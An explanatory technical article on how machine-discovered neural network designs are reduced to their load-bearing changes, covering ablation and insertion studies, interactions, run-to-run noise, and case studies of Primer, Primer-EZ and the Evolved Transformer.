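# Reducing machine-discovered neural network designs to the few changes that matter

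## What it means to reduce a searched design, and how it is tested

In neural architecture search, a program designs neural networks by choosing how many layers each has, which operations each layer performs and how the layers connect. It proposes designs, trains each one briefly, scores the results and builds new proposals from the better ones. The best designs have sometimes outperformed good hand-made networks. They also tend to differ in many small ways from anything an engineer would have drawn, and nobody can tell by inspection which differences matter.

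A reduction of a searched design is a simpler design, or a short rule, that keeps most of the original's advantage. In several well-studied cases, only a few of the changes found by the search matter. The best-known example is Primer, a language-model design found by a search at Google, which its discoverers reduced to two changes. Reductions are useful in practice because two changes are easier to copy into other software than twenty. They are also relevant to legibility, which is how well people can say what a design consists of, which parts matter and why.

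### The search loop

*Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a standard survey of the field, divides a search into three parts. The search space is the set of designs the search can propose, the search strategy determines which of them to try next, and performance estimation scores each candidate. Fully training and testing every candidate would take so much compute that a search could try only a few designs, so searches use shortcuts. One example, given in *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a later survey of a thousand papers, is predicting a candidate's final score from the early part of its learning curve. The most common shortcut in the cases below is a proxy task, which is a small, short training run that stands in for the full-size one.

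The search in *Primer* (So et al., 2021) could build almost any program from basic mathematical operations. Most such programs are useless. For example, 78% of random programs as long as a standard transformer became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. The search therefore started from copies of the transformer, the design behind most language models, which served as its seed, or starting design. It then proceeded by mutation, copying a promising candidate, altering the copy in one random way (deleting an instruction, inserting one, swapping two, or changing a number), and scoring the result.

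The researchers wanted the design with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, after 24 hours of training on one of Google's AI chips. During the search they instead trained each candidate for at most seven hours, because an ordinary transformer came within 90% of its 24-hour perplexity in that time. They also stopped the worse half of the candidates at each of four points during training. This reduced the average time to score a candidate to about 1.1 hours and let the search evaluate about 25,000 candidates. They then retrained the top 100 and chose the best.

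Searches run by language models have the same parts. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5.4 reads the earlier results, makes one coherent change to a training script, and trains for five minutes. It keeps the change if the validation loss (the prediction error on text held back from training) improves, and reverts it otherwise. Each run repeats this loop about a hundred times. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes the seed in the widely used autoresearch benchmark as a working transformer of roughly 50 million parameters, and the proxy as a 300-second training run.

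A search selects designs that perform well on a proxy, but that performance may not carry over to larger tasks. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for optimizers, the rules that adjust a network's weights during training, using a proxy that took under 20 minutes on one chip. Some of the intended uses were more than ten thousand times larger. In many of their searches, the score on larger tasks began to fall while the proxy score kept rising, and in half of 50 searches this happened early.

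### What searches alter: transformer blocks and cells

Two kinds of network recur in the literature on reductions, and a rough picture of each is enough.

A transformer represents text as a sequence of positions, each with its own list of numbers, and passes the sequence through a stack of identical blocks. One of the two main parts of a block, attention, moves information between positions. It multiplies each position's numbers by three learned matrices, or projections, to get a query, a key and a value. It compares each position's query with the keys of other positions and gives that position a weighted average of their values, with more weight where the query and key match well. Several copies of this process, called heads, run in parallel.

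The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It widens the position's list of numbers (from 512 to 2,048 in the Primer search's seed), applies a simple function to every entry, and narrows the list again. The original transformer uses the ReLU, max(*x*, 0), which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. One of Primer's two important changes is in this layer, and the other is in the attention layer.

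In image recognition, most searches have designed a cell instead of a whole network. A cell is a small graph of operations that is stacked many times to form the network. *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-Based Neural Architecture Search* (Wan, Ru and colleagues, 2022) describes the most influential version, which comes from a search method called DARTS. The cell takes the outputs of the two preceding cells as its inputs and has four intermediate nodes. Each node adds the results of two operations, each applied to a cell input or an earlier node, and the cell's output joins the four nodes. The search chooses each of the cell's eight operations from seven options, including several convolutions (filters that slide over the image), pooling and a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. This allows about a billion distinct cells and, because each network uses two different cells,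 about 10^18 networks. Cells that look quite different can share the feature that matters, such as being wide and shallow.

### Why the output carries leftovers

The loop removes mutations that lower the score but not those that leave it unchanged, so neutral mutations can survive alongside the useful ones that come before or after them. For example, the finished Primer program multiplies some of its internal values by −1.12. So and colleagues checked that this neither helps nor hurts, as expected, since the learned weights that follow can compensate for a constant factor.

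Researchers who evolve computer programs have known this problem for decades as bloat, and they call the inert stretches of code introns, after the non-coding stretches of DNA. *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming* offers an explanation. Any given behaviour has a shortest program that produces it but no longest one, because one can always add a line that does nothing. A search that moves among equally good programs therefore has far more room to lengthen them than to shorten them.

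Code that has no effect on the final program can also help the search. Chen and colleagues deliberately allowed such code because their mutations changed one statement at a time, so a substantial rewrite had to pass through stages at which some statements did nothing yet. By the end of their searches, about 70% of the statements in a program had no effect on its output. The *2019 Evolutionary Algorithms Review* (2019) also warns that cleaning up too early can damage a search. Programs do not always grow during a search, however. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 program searches by language models. On mathematical tasks, the best program ended at a median of 1.33 times its starting length. On competitive programming tasks, where the starting programs were already large, the length hardly changed.

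Noise can also let useless changes into a searched design. Scores vary between training runs of the same design, so if the search compares one run with one run, a change that does nothing will look like an improvement about half the time. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), a study of how to pay contributors to open research contests, simulated 200 proposed changes, 60% of them useless, and tested each with a single comparison of this kind. Useless changes received 36.6% of the payments, and the measured progress was more than twice the true progress.

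Some of the code left over from a search never affects the output, and software can find it without training anything. *AutoML-Zero* (2020), which evolved learning algorithms from scratch, shows a raw program beside its cleaned version. One of the deleted lines fills a vector with random numbers that don't affect the result. Other operations change the computed values but don't affect quality, and finding them requires a training run.

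Chen and colleagues simplified the program that became their optimizer, Lion, in two ways. After the automatic clean-up, they deleted an arcsine and a clipping step because quality did not drop without them. They then replaced three of the remaining statements, which squared a quantity, took the square root and divided the original quantity by the result, with a single operation that takes the quantity's sign. This made the program shorter without changing its behaviour, and much of the work of reducing a design is rewriting of this kind.

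### Ablation, insertion and three questions

There are two basic tests for operations that run. An ablation study starts from the finished design, removes one change at a time and measures how much performance drops. Removing a change usually means restoring what the original design had in its place. (Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, brought the term "ablation" into the field from surgery in the 1970s.) An insertion study starts from the original design, adds one change at a time and measures how much performance improves. In both, the researcher trains every variant from scratch, so the tests measure how well a network learns with or without a change, rather than how well a trained network works after a part is removed.

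So and colleagues score insertions and ablations on a common scale. If *P_b* is the perplexity before the modification and *P_m* the perplexity after it, they score an insertion as (*P_b* − *P_m*)/*P_b* and an ablation as (*P_m* − *P_b*)/*P_b*. Lower perplexity is better, so a positive score means that adding the change helped or that removing it hurt.

These tests are meant to identify which parts of a design produce its gain. A part that passes is a load-bearing modification: removing it loses much of the design's advantage, or adding it to the old design gains much of it. People often confuse the question of which parts matter with why those parts work and why the search picked them. For example, the factor of −1.12 contributes nothing to Primer's gain, so there is no benefit to explain, but the reason it is in the design is known. A random mutation put it there, and no later comparison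 counted against it. It is also common for engineers to know from clean tests that a part helps, and to copy it for years, without agreeing on why it helps.

A search can also select a part for reasons other than the part's merits. A search that scores candidates after a short training run will favour designs that learn fast early on, even if a slower design would do better with longer training. Pelleriti and colleagues make a related point about the best score of a search, which is what papers usually report. That score could come from a new algorithm, retuned constants in an old one, a recombination of ideas that the language model already knew, or overfitting to the scorer. An ablation alone cannot show why a search picked something. That requires the record of the search, or variants that differ from the winner in a controlled way.

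*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a 2026 guide, adds that ablations are evidence about what the components contribute but do not prove that the design is the best available.

### A worked example with two changes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a search returns a design that differs from its seed by two changes, A and B. The seed has a validation loss of 3.00 and the searched design has a loss of 2.90, which leaves an advantage of 0.10 to explain. There are four possible designs, and the losses of the two with only A or only B could turn out in quite different ways.

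| Design | A and B independent | A and B interchangeable | A and B need each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, neither change | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Seed with A only | 2.94 | 2.90 | 3.00 |
| Seed with B only | 2.96 | 2.90 | 3.00 |
| Both changes | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 |

If the changes are independent, adding A to the seed gains 0.06, removing A from the full design loses the same amount, and the shares of A and B sum to 0.10.

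If changes A and B are interchangeable because both fix the same weakness, removing either one alone loses none of the gain. A researcher who ran only the ablation would conclude that neither change matters, and might drop both and lose the whole advantage. In the insertion study, each change alone gains the full 0.10. The seed with A and the seed with B are then equally good reductions, and the data give no reason to call either change the true source of the gain.

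When A and B work only together, the errors are reversed, so insertion understates their value and ablation overstates it. Adding either change alone to the baseline has no effect, while removing either from the full design loses 0.10. Summing those two losses gives 0.20, twice the real advantage. The design can't be reduced to a single change because it needs both.

The quantity that separates the three columns is the interaction. Writing *L* for loss, it is

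*I* = *L*(both) − *L*(A only) − *L*(B only) + *L*(neither),

which comes to 0 in the first column, +0.10 in the second and −0.10 in the third. With a little rearranging, the loss from removing A equals the gain from adding A minus *I*. So with two changes, the disagreement between an ablation study and an insertion study *is* the interaction, and a paper that reports only one of the studies has left it out.

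In a cumulative insertion study, the researcher adds A, keeps it, and then adds B. The advantage is that the effects of the steps always sum to the total effect, but the credit each change gets depends on the order. If A and B are interchangeable, whichever is added first gets all the credit.

### More changes, and what one-at-a-time tests miss

Each change is either in or out, so *n* changes make 2^*n* possible designs, counting the seed and the finished design. An ablation study and an insertion study together cover at most 2*n* + 2 of them. For three changes, that is all eight designs. For four, it is ten out of sixteen, leaving out the six designs with exactly two changes. For ten, it is 22 out of 1,024.

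Without the missing designs, both studies can miss the entire effect. In another invented example with four changes, A works only with B, C works only with D, and either pair gives the full advantage. Adding any one change to the seed has no effect because its partner is absent, and removing any one from the full design has no effect because the other pair is intact. Both studies therefore measure zero effect for each of the four changes, even though the full design is better than its seed.

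Testing every subset is usually impractical, but a carefully chosen portion can be tested instead. In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied four optional components of a tool that helps AI agents set up simulations. They rejected one-at-a-time tests because two components might help only in combination. Instead, they ran a balanced half of the sixteen possible combinations, chosen so that the effects of pairs would not distort the estimate of each component's average effect.

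Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, did much the same for five published improvements to language models, running 16 of the 32 combinations twice each. Because the selection was balanced, the effect of each change could be estimated by comparing the average loss of all the runs that had it with the average of all the runs that lacked it. One of the five was a gate on the output of attention, with the feed-forward layers narrowed to compensate. The gate cut the loss by 0.019 when added alone to the baseline, but had no measurable effect when averaged over the selected combinations (+0.0018, with a margin of error of 0.0043). Judged by an insertion study alone, it would have seemed worth adding. Running only half the combinations makes some effects impossible to tell apart. The measured effect of the gate also includes any joint effect of the other four changes, and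 more repeats of the same combinations would not separate the two.

Sengupta's broader result is fairly reassuring for reducing designs. The large gains were mostly additive, and the design with all five changes had the lowest loss of those tested. The interactions were small but real. In the largest, turning on one change altered another's benefit by about 0.024, ignoring interactions among three or more changes. However, the models were small, and people had developed each of the five changes as an improvement in its own right. A search accepts each change on top of those it has already accepted, so its changes may well depend on each other more than Sengupta's did.

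### The smallest effect that a test can see

The four numbers in the table are not exact, although the discussion above assumes they are. Training begins from random weights and takes the data in a random order, and both affect the final loss. (Researchers call the number that fixes these choices a random seed, which is unrelated to the seed of a search.) *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares the remedy to measuring the same object twice to learn how precise a ruler is before claiming that two objects differ in length. Its researchers had skipped this step and found that they had been reporting differences too small for their measurements to resolve.

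The noise varies with the set-up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 in the final loss of a 300-million-parameter language model across five repeats. Sengupta measured 0.0036 on smaller models. The hypothetical advantage of 0.10 is well above either figure. An effect of 0.01 is much harder to distinguish from noise, and many of the minor parts of a searched design would have effects of about that size.

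By a standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly 16σ²/Δ² runs of each design, where σ is the standard deviation of single runs. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of runs needed. With σ at 0.008, a difference of 0.01 takes about ten runs of each design, and a difference of 0.005 takes about forty. *What Broke & Why* (2026) does this calculation for the reinforcement-learning stage of training. At the noise level measured there, detecting a gain of five percentage points takes 16 runs per side, and detecting a gain of two points takes about a hundred, which almost nobody runs.

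Interactions are even harder to detect. A simple comparison uses two noisy measurements, while an interaction uses four. With one run of each design, the standard deviation is therefore about 1.4σ for the comparison and 2σ for the interaction. At σ = 0.008, chance alone could produce an apparent interaction of 0.015 between two changes.

Repeating runs is a more reliable way to measure noise than estimating it without repeats, which can also give too high a figure. Sengupta first estimated the noise from a single set of runs with a standard statistical shortcut, and got a figure nearly six times too high. With that estimate, only three of the five changes stood out from the noise. Repeating the runs revealed a fourth, extra normalisation, and several of the interactions. For cells, Wan and colleagues counted an operation as important only if altering it changed the predicted accuracy by more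 than 0.1 percentage points on average, which is close to the noise among good cells. An operation below that threshold may still have an effect, but no single training run could show it.

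## Removing and adding parts one at a time: the Primer transformer

Primer's reduction is unusually well documented because David So and colleagues, who ran the search, also analyzed its result part by part and published the whole program. They tested each change by adding it to the original transformer and by removing it from Primer, in two software libraries.

### A search over basic operations

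Earlier searches for language networks mostly chose among ready-made parts, such as attention layers, while the Primer search combined lower-level operations. Its programs are lists of instructions, and each instruction applies one of 39 operations from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, to the results of earlier instructions. The operations include addition, squaring, sine, maximum, matrix multiplication and convolutions of several widths. A program can build attention, which is not one of the 39, from matrix multiplications and an exponential.

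The search started from the transformer because most random programs fail within minutes. So and colleagues divided the transformer into subprograms for its familiar components, such as self-attention, the ReLU and layer normalisation (which rescales each position's numbers to a standard mean and spread). Several instructions can call the same subprogram, so a single edit to it can take effect in many places. The program also has a bank of only two constants, and changing one of them changes every instruction that refers to it.

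The search kept a population of 100 programs. At each step it drew ten, added a mutated copy of the best one to the population, and removed the oldest program. The method comes from *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018), which explains that removing designs by age makes the search explore more widely instead of settling on the first good ones. If a mutation didn't change the computation, the search mutated the program again before training it.

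The search stopped the worse half of the remaining candidates at each of four hurdles, after about 14, 41, 95 and 203 minutes of training. Each stage lasted about twice as long as the one before and had half as many candidates, so all the stages used roughly the same compute. A fifth hurdle would have moved the first to before ten minutes, when So and colleagues found the scores too noisy. With the hurdles and the seven-hour limit, the search used about 1/21 of the compute needed to train every candidate for 24 hours, but it still took 1,146 chip-days.

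The search scored candidates by their perplexity after a fixed amount of training time, rather than a fixed number of steps. A change that slows each step can therefore still improve the score if the model learns enough more per step. Both of Primer's important changes slow each step. In the library used for the search, a transformer with the two changes runs at 21.0 steps per second, compared with 22.4 for the original.

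### From 39 lines to 55

With every subprogram written out in full, the transformer seed has 39 lines and Primer has 55. A line-by-line reading of the printed program shows that much of the increase is unnecessary code.

Six of the 55 lines compute values that no later line uses, and TensorFlow skips such lines when it runs the program. Three of the six are maximum operations. The other three form a complete projection, with its own convolution and scaling. Primer computes its queries from its keys, so this is probably the old query projection, which a mutation bypassed but the search never removed.

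Other lines run but have little effect. A transformer block normally adds the output of its attention layer to the layer's input, and does the same for the feed-forward layer. Primer adds each output twice. The learned weights just before the addition can compensate by halving the output, and So and colleagues say the change has essentially no effect. Primer also splits the wide part of its feed-forward layer into two projections of 2,304 numbers and joins the results, which is equivalent to one projection of 4,608.

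The search also changed the two constants. The floor of the ReLU went from 0 in the seed to −0.57 in Primer, and the multiplier on the attention scores went from 0.12 to −1.12. The new multiplier is the inert one mentioned earlier. The new floor means that the activation function in the printed program is not quite a squared ReLU. It computes max(*x*, −0.57)², which gives *x*² for any input above −0.57 and about 0.32 for anything lower. For an input of −0.3, for example, it gives 0.09, where a squared ReLU gives 0. So and colleagues set the floor back to zero when they described the change, so the squared ReLU, the best-known product of this search, is partly a human simplification of what the search found.

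### What became of each change

So and colleagues name seven changes and group the rest together. They rate the **squared ReLU**, max(*x*, 0)², as the most effective. It replaces the ordinary ReLU in the feed-forward layer and adds no parameters.

The second important change is a **depthwise convolution** after each query, key and value projection. A depthwise convolution mixes neighbouring positions separately within each channel, a channel being one place in the list of numbers that represents a position. Primer's is three positions wide. If *x*(*t*) is the value of one channel at position *t*, the convolution replaces it with

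*y*(*t*) = *w*₀*x*(*t*) + *w*₁*x*(*t* − 1) + *w*₂*x*(*t* − 2),

where each channel learns its own three weights. It looks only backwards, because a language model must not see the text it is trying to predict. As a result, a query, key or value carries some information about the two preceding positions before attention begins. In a model 512 channels wide, the three convolutions add 4,608 weights to a layer whose query, key and value projections already have 786,432.

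So and colleagues found that wider depthwise convolutions did not help and sometimes hurt, and the same was true of ordinary convolutions, which also mix the channels. In their tests, the more common order, with the depthwise convolution before the projection, gave a speedup factor of 1.54, compared with 1.76 for Primer's order. The speedup factor is the baseline's training compute divided by the compute that the new design needs to reach the same quality.

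The search also made Primer **share weights between queries and keys**. Primer computes the keys first and then multiplies them by a small learned matrix to get the queries. This generally made the model worse. The search rewarded anything that saved time, so it may have kept this change because it takes less computation. In the printed program, each head computes its queries from 48 numbers instead of 384.

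Two changes affect normalisation. Primer **normalises after the feed-forward layer** instead of before it, which helped in some tests but not in others. It also **alters the normalisation formula**. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean *μ* from a position's numbers and divides by their spread, the square root of the average of (*x* − *μ*)². Primer averages *x*(*x* − *μ*) instead. So and colleagues report that this was "not always effective", probably because the two averages are always equal in exact arithmetic. The expressions differ by *μ*(*x* − *μ*), which averages to zero. For the numbers 1, 2 and 6, whose mean is 3, the standard terms are 4, 1 and 9 and Primer's are −2, −2 and 18. Both sets add up to 14. Any effect the new formula appeared to have must have come from rounding or from noise between runs.

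With the **12x projection**, Primer's feed-forward layer expands each position's list of numbers by a factor of twelve, from 384 to 4,608, while the seed's expands it by a factor of four. This helped in every test at about 35 million parameters, the size used in the search, but So and colleagues left it out because it helped less in larger models.

They also left out **post-softmax gating**, although it improved perplexity, because a model that reads texts of different lengths can't use it. The softmax turns attention scores into weights, and the gating multiplies those weights by learned numbers. A position has one attention weight for each position it can attend to, so the number of multipliers depends on the length of the text. This wasn't a problem during the search, which always trained on sequences of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words).

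The remaining leftovers made no meaningful difference.

Two of the five named changes that So and colleagues dropped had improved the model under the conditions of the search. The benefit of one faded with scale, and the other was impractical. An ablation study measures what a part contributes in one setting, so the researchers also had to decide which settings they cared about.

### Four tests for each change

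David So and colleagues ran an insertion study and an ablation study of each change in two libraries, Tensor2Tensor, where the search had taken place, and T5. The libraries differ in how they split text into tokens and how they represent each token's position. T5 encodes the distance between two positions, while Tensor2Tensor gives each position its own code. A change that works only because of some quirk of Tensor2Tensor should fail in T5. The researchers made transfer between libraries their main criterion for recommending a change. Only the squared ReLU, the depthwise convolution and the 12x projection helped in all four tests, and dropping the 12x projection left the first two.

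The published perplexities show how the scoring formula works. In Tensor2Tensor the original transformer reached a perplexity of 35.44. Adding the depthwise convolution brought it down to 34.26, so the normalised gain is

(35.44 − 34.26) / 35.44 = 0.033,

or 3.3%. Adding the squared ReLU as well brought it down to 33.53, a total gain of 5.4%. In this order the convolution accounts for 1.18 of the 1.91 points gained and the squared ReLU for the other 0.73. Adding the squared ReLU first could divide the credit differently, as in the worked example with changes A and B. Perplexity varied by about 0.30 between runs of the original transformer, so the convolution's gain is well clear of the noise.

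There is also good evidence for the squared ReLU on its own. So and colleagues added it, but not the convolution, to Synthesizer, a rather different variant of the transformer that generates its attention weights without comparing queries and keys. Perplexity on C4, a large collection of web text, fell from 19.57 to 18.83, and the speedup was 1.96×.

All four tests used small models and a data set of single sentences averaging about 32 tokens, so they can't identify a change that helps only in large models or on long documents. The search had the same limitation and probably would not have found such a change either.

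### Does the two-change version keep the gain?

Testing changes one at a time can mislead if they depend on each other, so the reduced design should also be built and trained. So and colleagues did this with Primer-EZ, which adds only the squared ReLU and the depthwise convolution to a standard transformer. The first three rows below are for models of about 35 million parameters on the search task. The others are for models of 110 million parameters on C4 and on PG19, a collection of books, with texts of up to 512 tokens.

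| Test | Transformer perplexity | Primer perplexity | Primer-EZ perplexity | Primer speedup | Primer-EZ speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor2Tensor, TPUv2 chips | 35.44 | 33.77 | 33.53 | 2.12 | 2.34 |
| Tensor2Tensor, V100 chips | 37.19 | 35.06 | 35.16 | 2.13 | 2.03 |
| T5, TPUv2 chips | 23.30 | 22.71 | 22.62 | 1.72 | 1.75 |
| C4, shorter training | 20.61 | 19.82 | 19.83 | 1.68 | 1.71 |
| C4, longer training | 19.82 | 19.07 | 19.07 | 1.91 | 1.90 |
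| PG19, shorter training | 16.39 | 15.96 | 15.84 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| PG19, longer training | 15.83 | 15.31 | 15.37 | 1.81 | 1.98 |

Primer-EZ has the higher speedup in five of the seven comparisons and is close behind in the other two. On V100 chips, for example, the speedups are 2.13 ± 0.11 and 2.03 ± 0.09. In these tests the two changes keep essentially all of Primer's advantage. In the last row, Primer-EZ has a slightly worse final perplexity but a higher speedup. The two measures can disagree because speedup depends on how soon a model matches the fully trained baseline, while final perplexity is measured at the end of the model's own training.

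This comparison is less demanding than it looks, because the table's "Primer" is a version of the 55-line program from which So and colleagues had already removed the 12x projection, the gating and the inert leftovers. Unlike Primer-EZ, it still has the shared query and key weights, the moved normalisation and the altered formula. The first of these is harmful, the second has mixed effects and the third makes no mathematical difference, so it is unsurprising that Primer-EZ does just as well without them. The table doesn't show how much of the *raw* program's advantage Primer-EZ keeps. Primer-EZ might compare less well with the raw program at the model size used in the search, where the 12x projection helped a great deal.

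So and colleagues report that the full Primer can do better than Primer-EZ in Tensor2Tensor and in Lingvo, a third library, but they advise trying Primer-EZ first because it is easier to implement.

The apparent gain also depends on the baseline. So and colleagues compared both designs with Transformer++, a transformer with three published, human-designed improvements, including a gated feed-forward layer. On C4, after the longer training, perplexity was 19.82 for the original transformer, 19.28 for Transformer++ and 19.07 for Primer-EZ. Transformer++ therefore lowered perplexity by 0.54, compared with 0.75 for Primer-EZ. On PG19 the reductions were 0.19 and 0.46.

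### The large savings belong to Primer

The most often quoted savings in training compute are a factor of 4.2 for a model with 537 million parameters and a factor of 3 for one with 1.9 billion. Both were measured on Primer, not Primer-EZ.

The first comes from a copy of the training set-up in the original T5 paper. The T5 model needed 15,700 chip-hours to reach a perplexity of 13.25, and Primer needed 3,800. Against a T5 model with the same improvements as Transformer++, Primer's saving fell to a factor of two. So and colleagues warn that anyone can inflate a figure of this kind by training the baseline for longer. A model of fixed size improves more and more slowly as it trains, so the baseline uses much of its compute for a last small gain that the better model reaches early. In the C4 rows of the table, Primer's speedup rises from 1.68 to 1.91 when the baseline trains for about twice as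 long. So and colleagues copied an existing set-up so that they could not choose a training length that favoured Primer.

They also ran a comparison that avoids this problem by picking the best model size for each compute budget, using models with 23 to 385 million parameters. Loss then falls with compute *c* roughly as *L* = *ac*^(−*k*), where *a* and *k* are constants, so each design gives a nearly straight line on a logarithmic plot. The lines for the different designs were roughly parallel. This means a better design needs compute *c*/*b* to match the loss the old one reaches with *c*, and *b* stays the same at every quality level. If *b* = 2, for instance, the better design always needs half as much compute.

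The threefold saving at 1.9 billion parameters comes from a test modelled on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. With a third of the compute, Primer matched a standard transformer's perplexity of 14.3. It was also tested on 27 language tasks with a single example of each, and scored significantly better on five, worse on one and about the same on 21. For this test, So and colleagues removed Primer's shared query and key weights, which made it closer to Primer-EZ, but kept its changes to normalisation.

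Primer-EZ would probably have shown similar savings, since the two designs' results are so close at 110 million parameters. The nearest direct evidence is from Switch Transformer, a design in which each token uses only part of the network. Adding the two changes to a 550-million-parameter version gave speedups of 1.45 and 1.56. Later models provide evidence on the squared ReLU and short convolutions at larger sizes.

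The gain is also weaker for some other kinds of language model. So and colleagues tried Primer-EZ in a model where one network reads text with words missing and another writes the missing words. Its log perplexity was 1.787, barely better than Transformer++ at 1.792, while the original transformer scored 1.838. They trained Primer-EZ only once in this test, so the small difference is weak evidence that it beats Transformer++.

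### Squared ReLU as a gated unit with tied weights

The squared ReLU has a close relative among designs made by people. A gated unit is a feed-forward layer that multiplies two projections of the same input, so that one projection controls how much of the other gets through. In the version called ReGLU, the output is

*y* = *Ux* ⊙ max(*Vx*, 0),

where *U* and *V* are learned matrices and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose the two matrices are the same, so that *V* = *U*, and let *u* be one entry of *Ux*. The corresponding output is *u* · max(*u*, 0). If *u* is positive, this is *u* · *u* = *u*². If *u* is zero or negative, it is 0. In both cases the result is max(*u*, 0)², which is the squared ReLU.

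For example, let *x* = (2, 1) and let the rows of *U* be (1, 1) and (1, −4). Then *Ux* = (3, −2), and the ReLU turns this into (3, 0). Multiplying these two vectors entry by entry gives (9, 0), the same as squaring the ReLU's output. Now let *V* have rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so that *Vx* = (1, 2). ReGLU then gives (3 · 1, 0 · 2) = (3, 0). With separate matrices, the output can also be negative, which happens when the gate is open and the other projection is negative. A squared ReLU can't produce negative outputs, so it gives up some of ReGLU's flexibility.

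Squared ReLU uses one fewer weight matrix than ReGLU. A squared ReLU feed-forward layer that widens 512 numbers to 2,048 and narrows them again has about 2.1 million weights. At the same width, ReGLU's third matrix brings the total to about 3.1 million. To stay at 2.1 million, ReGLU would have to reduce the middle width from 2,048 to about 1,365.

So and colleagues take the algebra as a sign that the squared ReLU captures the benefits of gated units in a simpler form. In their comparison of 110-million-parameter models on C4, it beat the ordinary ReLU, ReGLU and SwiGLU (a gated unit with a smoother gate). The algebra makes the change much less mysterious, because it connects a product of random mutation to a family of layers that engineers already used. But it doesn't explain why multiplying two projections helps, or show whether the squared ReLU works for the same reason as the gated units,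 since the two differ whenever the gated unit's two projection matrices do.

### The Evolved Transformer: a gain spread over more changes

Two years before Primer, *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) described a similar search at Google with a less tidy result. The goal was a better network for translating English into German. Like the Primer search, this one started from the transformer and gave only the promising candidates longer training. A control search that started from random designs ended with a perplexity of 5.23, worse than the transformer's 4.75.

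A translation network has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. For each layer in the encoder and decoder, the search could choose among convolutions, attention layers and gated units. After trying about 15,000 candidates, it returned a design that So, Liang and Le describe as a set of 16 changes. They tested each change both by removing it and by adding it on its own, and trained every variant three times. The table gives each effect in points of perplexity, and a positive number means that the change is useful.

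| Change | Gain when added to the transformer | Loss when removed from the Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Four decoder blocks instead of three | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 11-wide separable convolution in the decoder | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 9-wide separable convolution in the encoder | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Extra 7-wide convolution branch in the decoder | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Swish (a smoother ReLU) in the decoder | 0.02 | 0.04 |
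| Gated unit in place of an attention layer in the encoder | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| The other ten changes together | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Sum of all sixteen | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The largest single change accounts for less than half of the full 0.28-point advantage in this set-up, so no one change explains it. David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le draw the same conclusion because every version of the Evolved Transformer with one change removed still beat every version of the transformer with one change added.

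The first three changes in the table account for nearly all of the gain, adding up to 0.27 by insertion and 0.25 by ablation. Most of the other effects are 0.02 or less, about as large as the variation between runs. A version with only those three changes might have kept most of the advantage, as Primer-EZ did, but the published tests cover only single changes.

Such a version would also have been too large for the search. Candidates had to have between 59.1 and 64.1 million parameters, and a transformer with the extra decoder block has 69.6 million. Liang and Le therefore suggest that some of the harmful changes survived because they saved parameters and so made room for the extra block. Perplexity alone doesn't reveal this kind of dependence, in which a part makes the model worse but is still needed to keep the design within its limits. Because the extra block adds parameters, the 0.13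 points gained by adding it include the benefit of having a bigger model.

The ablation shows that the wide convolutions at the bottom of the encoder and decoder matter, but that their branching matters much less. Removing the second branch from either the encoder or the decoder worsens the score by only about 0.01 points. Google Research's *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* describes these branched convolutions as the design's most interesting feature because the same pattern appeared in both places.

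The Evolved Transformer did poorly when the later Primer paper compared designs by training compute. On the Primer search task in T5, it ran 18.7 steps per second, against 23.9 for the original transformer, and its speedup was 1.23. On C4, it completed only 351,000 steps in the time the original took to complete 525,000. Its speedups there were 0.89 and 0.98, which means it needed more compute than the original to reach the same quality. Its layers have fewer parameters than standard ones, so it needs more layers to match the original's parameter count, and the extra depth slows it down.

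The design from the 2019 search still beat the original transformer on C4 when both were trained for the same number of steps, with a perplexity of 19.37 against 19.82. That search had compared candidates by training steps, so it did not penalize slow designs, while the Primer search compared them by training time.

The two searches could also make different changes. For activation functions, the 2019 search could choose only among the ReLU, a leaky ReLU, Swish and no activation, and it could not modify them. According to So and colleagues, it could not have expressed any of Primer's changes except the ones that resize layers. In the Primer search, squaring was one of the 39 basic operations and the ReLU was a subprogram that the search could edit, so it could square the ReLU's output by inserting a single instruction.

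## Randomised variants and theory: why searches chose wide, shallow cells

The tests on Primer show which changes matter, but not why the search kept them. Shu, Wang and Cai (2019) studied this question for image-recognition cells in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*. They found that the best cells from five well-known searches had a similar wide, shallow shape, and compared them with randomly altered copies. They concluded that this shape makes a network learn quickly, and that searches chose it because they score candidates after too little training.

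### The width and depth of a cell

Shu and colleagues studied how the nodes in a cell connect, ignoring the operations. They measured normal cells, which keep the image size and make up most of the network, rather than the two reduction cells, which shrink the image. Each intermediate node has two sources.

A cell's depth is the number of connections on the longest path from an input to the output. Its width is the sum of its intermediate nodes' contributions. A node with *c* channels contributes *c* if both its sources are cell inputs, *c*/2 if only one is, and zero if both are intermediate nodes.

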